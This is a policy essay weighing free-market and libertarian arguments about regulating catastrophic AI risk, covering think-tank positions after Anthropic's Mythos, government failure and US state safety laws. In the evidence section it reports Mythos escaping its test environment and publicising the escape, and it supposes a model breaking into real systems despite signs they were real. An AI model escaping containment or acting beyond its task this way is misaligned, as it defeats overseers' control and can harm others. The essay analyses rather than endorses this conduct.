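Ball is sceptical that AI will cause human extinction, though he says he can't prove it won't. One reader asked him to explain his scepticism given warnings from Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The question was a good one because the essay gives no detailed reason for accepting one danger and rejecting the other. Ball could answer that he has seen AI systems capable of helping with devastating cyberattacks, but none with the goal of killing people.

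### Attacks from both sides

Ball had argued for guardrails against catastrophic risk in a *New York Times* article with Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, many of his former allies among the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, then denounced him as a turncoat. He wrote his defence in reply, rejecting the suggestion that he is secretly working for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets control of its regulator.

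One reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, objected that what people call dangerous AI is just dangerous information in a slightly more accessible form, so controlling AI means controlling information. He also thought that catastrophic risk could not be eliminated, and that even modest rules would help companies like Anthropic become gatekeepers. He might support a rule that did not amount to a moratorium on openly available models.

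The claim about information depends partly on what a model does. It is fairly convincing if the model only repeats what a library contains. It is much less convincing if the model finds a hospital's computers, writes software to break into them and runs it, because no library book does that. Calling these actions information would not reduce the harm to the hospital.

Compact, a magazine critical of free-market orthodoxy, argued from the opposite side that leaving the AI industry alone could produce the top-down project that classical liberals fear. It said that classical liberals oppose state control because they fear tyranny, but that some people in the industry believe they are building an instrument of world government. It connected this to Nick Bostrom's idea of a *singleton*, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. An AI project might become that agency if it got far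 enough ahead.

Ball replied that he didn't think a singleton was likely. He thought the Industrial Revolution was a better precedent, because it remade the world in ways that nobody predicted, often without people's consent, and ended well. This is another disagreement about facts. If one company could use AI to rule the world, a classical liberal would have as much reason to stop it as to stop a conquering army, but if companies will go on competing, the same principles are a reason to leave them mostly alone.

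Some conservatives would regulate much more than Ball would. In *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute called the libertarian strategy of doing nothing "a very risky gamble". He cited warnings of catastrophe as well as worries about children, competition and political bias, so his case for intervention would hold even if the catastrophic risk were zero.

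### The institutes after Mythos

Many free-market institutes had to reconsider their positions in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) recalls someone in national security telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". He thinks the remark was fundamentally true.

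The Foundation for American Innovation published *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) within two weeks, rejecting the idea of leaving the matter entirely to the market. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026), the economics writer James Pethokoukis concluded instead that Mythos had changed the political debate but not the right answer, and that whether Anthropic had exaggerated hardly mattered for public policy. But that question matters a great deal to a classical liberal who wants to know whether there is a harm to prevent.

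The Cato Institute, probably the best-known libertarian think tank in the United States, changed its emphasis over the summer. In May, Cato analyst Juan Londoño accepted in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that models like Mythos could enable even an amateur to launch a large cyberattack, but he still thought the government was overreacting. He wanted it to rely on voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates models. His colleague Jennifer Huddleston wrote in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026) that the light-touch principles she had set out in 2023 still held, though particular concerns such as cybersecurity might need a narrow response.

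On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the government had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two of its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't easily comply any other way. The Cato Institute then published a largely favourable review of a draft federal bill that would make the biggest developers publish safety plans and hire independent auditors. Cato worried that licensing the auditors could lead to regulatory capture. But its greatest concern, unusually for libertarians, was that most of the new system would expire after three years.

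By July, Londoño was calling on Congress to create a system by law. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argued that the government's informal vetting might be worse than an agency that approved models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. He wanted clear rules only for "significant risks". In October, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he described a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as in many ways a positive step. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he was also open to a federal law if it replaced the various state laws. After the November elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) again called for light regulation that dealt with "core concerns".

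Cato therefore went from preferring voluntary tests to welcoming some compulsory disclosure and auditing. Its analysts were mainly reacting to an administration that had restricted a model without publishing its reasons, and they didn't say they had raised their estimate of the danger. Cato's new position is close to what Ball had recommended in his fourth reason, but Cato reached it without adopting his view of the risk.

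R Street changed less. In June, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to the government's escalating intervention against Anthropic, according to R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). In September, Thierer and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), they warn that the bill would damage growth, national security and free speech. Ball would also oppose the pause, so the article is little evidence of how far R Street disagrees with him over misuse.

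Howell (2026) of AEI argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models. She thinks developers can't be expected to manage the risk alone. Her argument is sensible if the danger depends on how well a bank or power station protects itself, but a bank's precautions will not help much against an engineered virus.

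### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The evidence for catastrophic misuse is strongest in cybersecurity. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins 2026) reports that major companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Even Londoño, who thought the government was overreacting, wrote in the Washington Examiner that such models could find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply.

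Finding a software flaw means discovering a weakness, while exploiting it means building a tool that uses the weakness to break in. If a hospital hasn't installed the repair for a flaw that the manufacturer has already announced, a model that can exploit the flaw is enough for an attacker. A bank that installs every repair on the day it appears is in more danger from a model that can find flaws nobody knows about. Skill at exploiting known flaws is therefore a good reason to worry about careless organisations, but less reason to expect well-defended ones to collapse at the same time.

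Anyone who calls catastrophic misuse pure science fiction now has to answer the warnings about Mythos, but those warnings do not establish how likely a catastrophe is. Defenders can use the same models to repair their software, and Anthropic gave some of them early access for that purpose. A model's skill at hacking also does not show that it can help someone cause a pandemic, which requires biological knowledge, materials and a laboratory. Broughel's exception for pathogens would need separate evidence, such as a trial in which beginners with a model did much better at the relevant laboratory work than beginners without one.

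There is also new evidence of AI systems acting in ways nobody directed. Thayer describes a test in which Mythos escaped the isolated environment where Anthropic was running it and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had escaped on obscure public websites.

A more serious case would be a model that broke into real companies' computers during a test. Suppose the developer tells the model it is in a simulation, but a setup mistake has connected it to the internet. The model sees signs that the systems are real but ignores them and continues its task, without trying to hide what it is doing.

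A sceptic could fairly reply that people set the task, gave the model false information and made the mistake that connected it to the internet. The model wouldn't be rebelling against anyone. But such a case would make it harder to believe Andreessen's claim that people control AI like any other technology, because the model would have kept acting despite signs that it was in the wrong environment, which an ordinary tool such as a drill can't do.

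Huang and colleagues' three conditions for loss of control are divergent aims, the ability to do serious harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. Such evidence bears mainly on the first two, since Mythos did something nobody had asked for and the model in the hypothetical case also enters real systems. It is much weaker evidence of the third, because Mythos publicized its escape and the hypothetical model hides nothing. Huang and colleagues multiply the three scores, so a low score on the third condition would keep the total low.

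To cause extinction, an AI system would have to escape, keep running while people tried to stop it, and obtain some means of killing everyone. Mythos's escape from its test environment is some evidence about the first step but very little about the others.

People can also agree about what a model did, reason correctly from it, and still disagree about the risk of extinction. Suppose such escapes are five times as likely in a world where AI will eventually kill everyone as in a world where it won't. Someone who had thought the chance of extinction was 10% should raise it to about 36%. Someone who had thought it was 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 2,000. Yet a 1-in-2,000 chance would amount to four million expected deaths, so even the sceptic's estimate could justify some precautions.

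A free-market writer who says that nobody has proved the danger should also be sympathetic to rules that make AI developers report incidents, because most of the relevant facts are inside the companies. Otherwise he is asking the public for proof that only the developers can supply. European law requires the developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain, and favours a broader reading of it together with stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

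### Who would change their minds?

One way to separate disputes about facts from disputes about principle is to ask who would still object to any restriction if everyone agreed on a 10% chance of catastrophe within a few years.

Broughel already accepts strict measures against harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. Thierer's rule would also permit action against a concrete, near-term threat, though he might disagree with Ball about when a threat becomes concrete. Londoño's reference to "significant risks" leaves room for similar action. None of them would have to give up a principle to support a narrow law against catastrophic misuse. Ball might accept stronger measures against loss of control if AI systems began to hide from the people monitoring them.

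Frazier (2026), in *The AI Future*, which Cato republished, also favours changing policy as people learn more. He rejects predictions of certain doom and of endless prosperity, and he thinks technologists would say AI has progressed beyond their wildest expectations. Anyone who accepts this should be cautious about arguments from 2022 and 2023 that relied on AGI being far away.

A 10% chance of catastrophe would only partly persuade McGinnis. He would have to give up his claim that the danger is improbable and not imminent, but he could still say that regulators don't know what to prohibit and that countries can't verify compliance with a treaty. New methods of inspecting data centres would do more to change his mind than a higher estimate of the risk.

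Other objections don't depend on the probability of catastrophe. Rothbard required proof of an actual invasion of someone's rights, and a 10% chance is not proof. Law & Liberty endorses a rule that the law may punish electronic speech after the fact but not restrain it beforehand. If an AI model's output is speech, that rule forbids restraining it beforehand, however dangerous it might be. An anarcho-capitalist would deny that the state has any special authority to act.

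Some people on the other side would not change their minds in light of evidence either. Someone who treats extinction as an infinite loss will favour restricting AI whether the chance of it is 1 in 10 or 1 in a trillion, so no test that leaves some chance of disaster can reassure them. A classical liberal has good reason to resist that argument, because it would justify restricting almost anything.

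Finally, some free-market writers would accept the 10% figure and agree that the state may in principle act against such a danger, but still oppose giving it the power to do so. They think governments would use that power badly enough to leave people in more danger than before. This is also a factual claim, but it is about how governments behave, so evidence about AI models can't settle it.

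## The danger from the state that would do the regulating

Even if AI developers impose a huge risk on other people, a government might not reduce it. *Government failure* occurs when state action makes an outcome worse because officials have poor information or bad incentives, or because they abuse their power. *Public choice* economists such as James Buchanan look for such failures by assuming that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as other people do.

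Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) applies this reasoning to AI. Tabarrok accepts that AI companies put the world at risk and that competition may push them to go too fast. But he thinks this justifies regulation only if governments can reliably improve the companies' incentives, and he finds it hard to see why they would.

### Short terms and poor information

Tabarrok expects politicians to neglect existential risk because most of the loss would fall outside their own country and after the next election. If an expected loss fell evenly on everyone in the world over the next 20 years, a leader who cared only about his own four-year term and his own country, with 4% of the world's people, would count 0.8% of the loss. By comparison, the company in Ball's example bore 16%. Tabarrok thinks governments already behave this way when they run up debts and subsidise fossil fuels.

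His argument is weaker when the danger is near in time. If a cyberattack could shut down a country's hospitals next year, its president has good reason to care, because voters would blame him.

One LessWrong reader asked why anyone would trust firms with existential risk when they care only about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners look ahead because neglect lowers the price of what they own, which is why a homeowner repairs a roof early. But an AI company's share price does not reflect the deaths of strangers whom the company will never compensate.

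Politicians may also misunderstand the danger. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman of OpenAI that Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib restate Hayek's argument that planners face a more basic problem than misunderstanding, because workers and consumers know many things they cannot put into words. People reveal this knowledge when they choose among goods at different prices, and some of it may not exist until they choose, so even a ministry with excellent computers couldn't collect it. This is a strong argument against letting officials decide which AI products people need, but a weaker one against safety rules, because no market price measures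 how likely a model is to escape from a laboratory.

### Lobbies, armies and emergencies

Established companies often shape the rules that bind them. Tabarrok's example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes American agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. He says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Environmentalists fought for the law, but it now slows the switch to clean energy. Tabarrok expects permits for AI models to go wrong in a similar way.

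Companies can also weaken rules they dislike. In May 2026, President Trump scrapped a draft executive order on AI after the industry objected, according to CIO Dive. The version he signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models, down from 90 in the draft (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, 2026). Perhaps 90 days was needlessly long, but the public had little chance to judge.

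Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who replied to Tabarrok, feared that rules based on testing would produce a pause that did not apply to the biggest companies, which most needed one. He thought a plain pause would be harder to corrupt. A classical liberal who accepts this faces an awkward choice, because the rule hardest for companies to manipulate also restricts people the most.

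Armed forces want powerful technology too. Tabarrok points out that governments strictly regulated civilian nuclear power while racing one another to build nuclear weapons. He expects them to restrict private AI while putting AI into drones, policing and propaganda. The American military already wanted fewer limits on Claude than Anthropic did. It had signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

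Another LessWrong reader replied that governments will work on military AI whether or not they regulate companies. That seems right, since armed forces don't need a safety law to see that AI has military uses. The military's interest in AI is therefore mainly a reason to oppose rules that would give the armed forces more control over it, and a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that makes companies publish their test results.

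Finally, officials may keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. Roger Bate (2026), in *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic*, says that during the Covid pandemic governments treated speculative harms as certain, marginalised dissent and turned emergency measures into long-term policy. He adds that a company that makes a mistake faces lawsuits and competitors, while a state acting to prevent a catastrophe can call its failures necessary and keep the evidence secret. Bate does not count how many powers outlasted the pandemic, and governments did lift their lockdowns. But his point about secrecy strengthens Mill's warning that governments easily abuse preventive powers.

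The June order shows how quickly a government's role can grow. It was voluntary and did not require official approval to release a model, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). On the day Trump signed it, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make the order's protections mandatory, Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. By October, Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing system.

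### Surgery on a patient who may be healthy

Kokotajlo's main reply to Tabarrok was that supporters of regulation already know it often goes badly. They support it because they expect things to go even worse without it, just as surgeons operate on patients who would otherwise probably die.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered with advice from Scott Garrabrant that people who think everything is doomed should try not to mess anything up. Humanity's best hope may be that they are wrong, in which case a drastic remedy could do great damage. Ngo thought the measures the most worried people wanted might lead to totalitarianism, or give AI to governments that were worse than companies at controlling it.

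Suppose, using invented figures, that the surgery saves 20 of every 100 sick patients and kills 5 of every 100 healthy ones. If a patient has a 50% chance of being sick, operating raises his chance of survival by 7.5 percentage points. If he has only a 10% chance of being sick, operating lowers his chance of survival by 2.5 points. Kokotajlo and Ngo could therefore agree about how dangerous regulation is and still disagree about whether to regulate, because they disagree about how serious the risk from AI is.

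Kokotajlo and Tabarrok may disagree less about modest measures. Kokotajlo said he did not want more of every kind of AI regulation. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could build human-level AI in secret, and to publish their reasons for thinking those systems safe. At the other extreme, he suggested a single United Nations project in which many countries would vote on each large training run. Tabarrok's argument is much stronger against the United Nations project than against publication.

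### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that some discoveries might make far stronger government necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over ten years. The condition is semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing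 terrible crimes, and no global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Ordinary policing could not stop them all. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a necklace with cameras and microphones, an AI system looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch whatever it flags. He estimates that this would cost $140 a person each year, or less than 1% of the world's output.

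Tabarrok has answered that a state with such powers would itself be a leading source of catastrophe. In many of history's deadliest events, governments killed or starved people within their own borders. A world government would have to crush dissent to keep its power, and would want the most dangerous weapons for itself. No rival state would exist to restrain it or take in refugees. He adds that a government able to solve a problem may not do so, and thinks cheap vaccines or better masks might protect people from a plague without surveillance.

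Vaccines and masks are a good reason to doubt that any particular invention is a black ball, but they don't refute Bostrom, because an invention they could make safe would not be a black ball. Bostrom also doesn't claim that the surveillance would be worth having overall. He leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He warns that a system of "turnkey totalitarianism" would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it for that purpose. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

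How much surveillance a state would need to prevent AI misuse depends on how many people have the dangerous system. If only five companies can train it, inspectors can watch those five. But if one of them publishes the weights of a model that can design a plague, a state that wanted to prevent every misuse might have to watch millions of computers. Someone who fears the surveillance necklaces Bostrom describes therefore has a reason to support limits on the companies before that happens.

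### Elections, markets and the long run

Goldstein and Salib defend markets and democracy as the best institutions even for a distant future with very advanced AI and colonies in space, but they want democratic governments to correct market failures. They think AI may help officials calculate Pigouvian taxes and make bargaining easy enough for people to settle some externalities themselves, as Coase imagined.

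*Selectorate theory*, which explains a leader's choices by how many supporters he needs to stay in power, answers part of Tabarrok's complaint about politicians. Suppose a leader has $10 billion to spend. A dictator who depends on 100 generals can give each of them $100 million. A president who depends on 50 million voters can give each only $200, so he would do better to spend it on a public good worth $300 to each of them. Democracies should therefore supply more public goods than dictatorships.

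However, the voters an American president must please are living Americans. The theory gives him a reason to protect them from an engineered virus, but little reason to spend their money on protecting foreigners or future generations. It therefore doesn't answer the strongest part of Tabarrok's argument.

Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it lets people correct mistakes. Voters needn't know the best policy in advance if they can see that things are going badly and remove the government. This should reassure people who fear that a safety rule will prove foolish, provided elections continue. But voters could not correct a mistake after an extinction, or after a government had used its powers to stop holding elections. The argument therefore favours rules that voters can easily repeal, and gives more reason to avoid both irreversible outcomes.

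Goldstein and Salib answer the fear that one institution might use AI to lock in its values forever by arguing that elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance. They also offer the reassurance that if one company owned all the AI labour in a democracy, voters could easily expropriate it or regulate it heavily and share out the proceeds. A classical liberal may find this second reassurance less comforting, and Ball would probably regard the voters' power to do this as part of the problem.

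They call some proposals "faint-heartedly liberal" because these sound liberal but might require illiberal force. One is the "long reflection", a safe period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would debate its values before doing anything irreversible. At 3% growth, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a government that wanted to delay radical change that long would have to stop ordinary growth. An indefinite worldwide ban on advanced AI might face the same difficulty, but a pause of a few months would not.

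### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

To compare the dangers, let *r* be the amount by which a rule reduces the chance of catastrophe, and *C* how bad the catastrophe would be. Let *K* be the rule's direct cost, such as delayed medicines. Finally, let *t* be the amount by which the rule raises the chance of lasting tyranny, and *T* how bad that would be. The rule is worthwhile if:

*r* × *C* > *K* + *t* × *T*

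If tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, a rule that cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points is worthwhile, leaving aside its direct cost, only if it adds less than 0.6 points to the chance of tyranny. The limit falls to 0.3 points if the two outcomes are equally bad, and to 0.15 points if tyranny is twice as bad. One reader who replied to Tabarrok thought extinction would be preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state.

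Matthew Barnett, another reader, used the share of the population that dies each year, about 0.7%, to estimate the direct harm of delaying AI by a year. If advanced AI would have saved all those people, a one-year pause must reduce the chance of everyone's death by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. If the pause also adds 0.4 points to the chance of a tyranny half as bad as extinction, the required reduction rises to more than 0.9 points. Kokotajlo thought that a well-timed pause would reduce the chance of extinction by at least ten points. Barnett, who put the whole risk at not much more than 10%, doubted it.

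A duty to publish test results might reduce the risk by only 0.1 points. But if it costs almost nothing and adds 0.01 points to the chance of tyranny, its benefit is still 20 times the harm. Government failure can therefore be a good reason to reject a pause but not to reject every rule.

Lobbyists and ignorant officials mostly make *r* smaller, and could make it negative if a rule held back careful companies and spared reckless ones. Military ambition and lingering emergency powers mostly make *t* larger. But *t* can also be negative. Wei Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, supported a pause partly because he thought advanced AI would itself make totalitarianism more likely.

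Nobody can measure the risk of extinction or the risk of tyranny well. The same standard of evidence should apply to both, so someone who dismisses a one-in-a-million guess about extinction shouldn't treat a one-in-a-million guess about tyranny as decisive. A strict follower of Nozick would reject the comparison if the regulation itself violated rights.

### Would narrow rules prevent a state monopoly?

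Ball makes a practical case for defining the state's role early. His case implies that narrow rules on catastrophic risk would make tyranny less likely, because they would help prevent a state monopoly on frontier AI. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he quotes Tyler Cowen, who wants methods that are useful for safety and give governments "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

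Suppose there is a 5% chance that the American government will monopolise AI and use it to establish a lasting tyranny. Ball might expect a narrow rule to lower that chance to 4%, while Tabarrok might expect the same rule to raise it to 6%. If tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe, each change matters as much as a change of 0.5 points in the chance of catastrophe. If the rule also cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 points, Ball would see a net benefit of 0.8 points and Tabarrok a net harm of 0.2 points. They would disagree about the rule even if they agreed on how much it reduced the chance of catastrophe.

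Events in 2026 support Ball's prediction that the state would get involved. The government punished Anthropic in a dispute over military use, restricted two of its models and set up an unpublished testing framework. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Republicans of abandoning free markets by giving the government stakes in private companies. In October, Spencer Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued from the left that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

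However, calls for a government takeover of AI are weak evidence that one will happen. According to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for central management or state ownership. Yet the American government did not take over the computer industry or the internet.

There is much less evidence for the other half of Ball's argument, that a narrow law would hold the state back. A safety law would not necessarily have stopped the Pentagon from demanding fewer limits on Claude, because that dispute was over a contract. The courts gave Anthropic only partial protection, because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws. Kelley reported that the California judge who rejected one found no meaningful threat to national security, but the appeals court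 thought the department had sufficient grounds for the other. This suggests that legal limits can restrain officials, but that a narrow new law may achieve little while officials can still use broad old ones.

Bostrom makes a point about surveillance similar to Ball's. He says a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. One reader who replied to Ball feared the opposite, that a review of models before release could become full control under a later president.

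Either view can explain the growth of the June order. Tabarrok could say that a voluntary arrangement expanded as public choice theory predicts, and Ball could say that it expanded because Congress had passed no law to contain it. The best evidence would be a comparison of governments that adopted narrow rules early with similar governments that did not, to see which later seized or blocked more models. Even that comparison could mislead, because the governments most eager to control AI might also be the first to pass rules.

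In the United States, Ball's argument would gain support if Congress passed a narrow law and officials then stopped using export controls and supply-chain labels ad hoc. It would gain more if this restraint lasted through a frightening incident, when officials would be most tempted to go further. Tabarrok's view would look much stronger if legislators instead added new purposes to the law each year, or if officials used companies' safety reports to decide which models to take for the military.

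## AI safety laws judged by each liberal principle

California, New York and Illinois have passed narrow laws on catastrophic AI risk. Other people want much stronger measures, including pausing AI development and having the government take over AI companies.

The table lists these measures roughly from least to most coercive and shows how each fares under Mill's rules for prevention, Nozick's account of risk, Rothbard's demand for an overt act, and an economist's cost-benefit comparison. The results assume that the danger is serious enough for Mill to call it a definite risk.

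| Measure | Who must do what, and when | Mill | Nozick | Rothbard | Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | Developers publish plans before release and report incidents afterwards | Yes | Probably | No | Yes, if cheap |
| Whistleblower protection | Developers may not punish staff who report a danger | Yes | Yes, if the danger wrongs others | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Large developers pay for a yearly inspection | Yes | Probably | Only by contract | Depends on the auditor |
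| Customer records | Sellers record who is buying and why, at the sale | Yes, for dangerous uses | Doubtful | No | Yes, if narrow |
| Testing before release | Developers let outsiders test a model first | Yes | If the risk may be high | No | If the delay is short |
| Licences | Developers wait for official permission | If based on their conduct | If unlicensed release is too risky | No | Depends on officials' mistakes |
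| A pause | All developers stop training advanced models | Doubtful | Yes, above some level of risk | No | Only if the time makes AI safer |
| State ownership | Owners hand over their companies | No | No | No | Rarely |

A measure is more coercive the more it forbids and the more discretion it gives officials, so the ranking of measures can change with their details. A licence granted to anyone who passes a published test might restrict people less than a rule requiring companies to keep every customer's conversations for ten years.

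### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. That group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, gave its advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

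Most of the duties in California's SB 53 fall on companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

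New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder version, which she signed in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act has two tiers of duties, and the heavier tier applies to large developers, who must publish and follow frameworks, as in California. They must report an incident within 72 hours, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

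Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2028, those with revenue above $500 million must also pay for an annual independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and private citizens have no right to sue under it, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

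A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company these rules cover, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The laws therefore rely much more on publicity than on fines.

The revenue threshold exempts small companies from the paperwork, but it fits Nozick's theory badly. He thought the case for stopping a risky act was strongest when the person responsible couldn't pay for the harm, and a start-up with a dangerous model could pay far less than Google. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

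### Why compelled disclosure divides supporters of liability

Rothbard and Gabriel Weil would both make an AI company pay for an injury it caused, though Rothbard would require much stronger proof. Their followers would disagree about a duty to publish safety information.

Weil's scheme depends on juries and insurers being able to estimate how dangerous a model is, so its supporters have good reason to want disclosure. Suppose an AI agent's mistake at a hospital does $20 million of harm to patients, who have only a 10% chance of discovering that AI was involved. The developer then expects to pay $2 million. If a law required disclosure to the patients, and this raised their chance of winning damages to 60%, the developer would expect to pay $12 million. It would have six times as much financial reason to prevent the mistake, without any change to the liability rules.

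SB 53 does less for victims than it could, because it exempts incident reports from public-records requests. Its fines are also too small to make a company report a mistake if reporting it would add $10 million to what the company expects to pay, since hiding it would cost at most $1 million.

A follower of Rothbard would say that a court can already order a defendant to hand over evidence once somebody sues, whereas a duty to publish also applies to companies that nobody has accused of anything. Most of the incidents that SB 53 makes companies report involve a death or an injury. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mill would call that a probability of damage, but Rothbard would say that it is not an overt act against anyone, so the state has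 no right to demand a report.

Nozick is closer to Mill here. In chapter 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he wrote that someone about to be tried by a protection agency has a right to information showing that its procedure is reliable and fair, and may resist until he gets it. The argument extends quite naturally to a company about to expose people to a danger they can't assess. They may not know enough to say that the company is violating their rights, and the company is the one that could tell them.

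Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would replace some liability with disclosure. A developer that published a safety protocol and met the bill's other conditions would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A libertarian who thinks victims should be compensated has to oppose that exchange, even if he likes the protocol, because the victims would give up their claims and the company would get the benefit.

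A duty to follow a published safety framework is easier to justify in a minimal state than a duty to write one. A company that advertises safety tests and secretly skips them deceives its customers and investors, and even a minimal state punishes fraud. But this argument is hard to extend to the bystanders harmed in a catastrophe, because fraud generally requires that the victim relied on the promise, and they may never have heard of the framework.

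### Whistleblowers and auditors

SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who work on serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities. Illinois adds confidential channels for raising concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An economist would count this among the least expensive measures available. A company that hid its mistake at a hospital would have to worry that an engineer might report it, and that it would then have to pay both the fine and the damages.

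The libertarian objection to protecting whistleblowers is freedom of contract. A company may want to hire only people who promise to keep its secrets, and anyone who refuses is free to work elsewhere. Rothbard thought courts should enforce a contract only where it transferred property, so he would not have forced an engineer to keep a mere promise of silence, but he would have let the company fire her. Nozick's followers have a better reason to protect her if the danger she reports violates other people's rights, since she and the company can't sign away a third person's right to defend himself.

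Audits go further because the company must let in outside auditors and pay for their work. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' reports on themselves to independent verification. But SB 315 requires a *compliance* audit, so an auditor could confirm that a company tested whether its model would help users with pathogens, as it promised in its framework, without finding out whether the tests were any good. Companies with vague frameworks might pass most easily.

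Sauer would have had a judge first decide whether the neighbours' concern was reasonable. Illinois uses a developer's computing power and revenue, rather than a hearing, to determine whether its law applies. This is quicker and less open to bias, but it will include some developers whom no reasonable neighbour would fear. Rothbard would accept an audit only if the developer agreed to it, perhaps because an insurer refused to cover the company without one.

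### Records of dangerous customers

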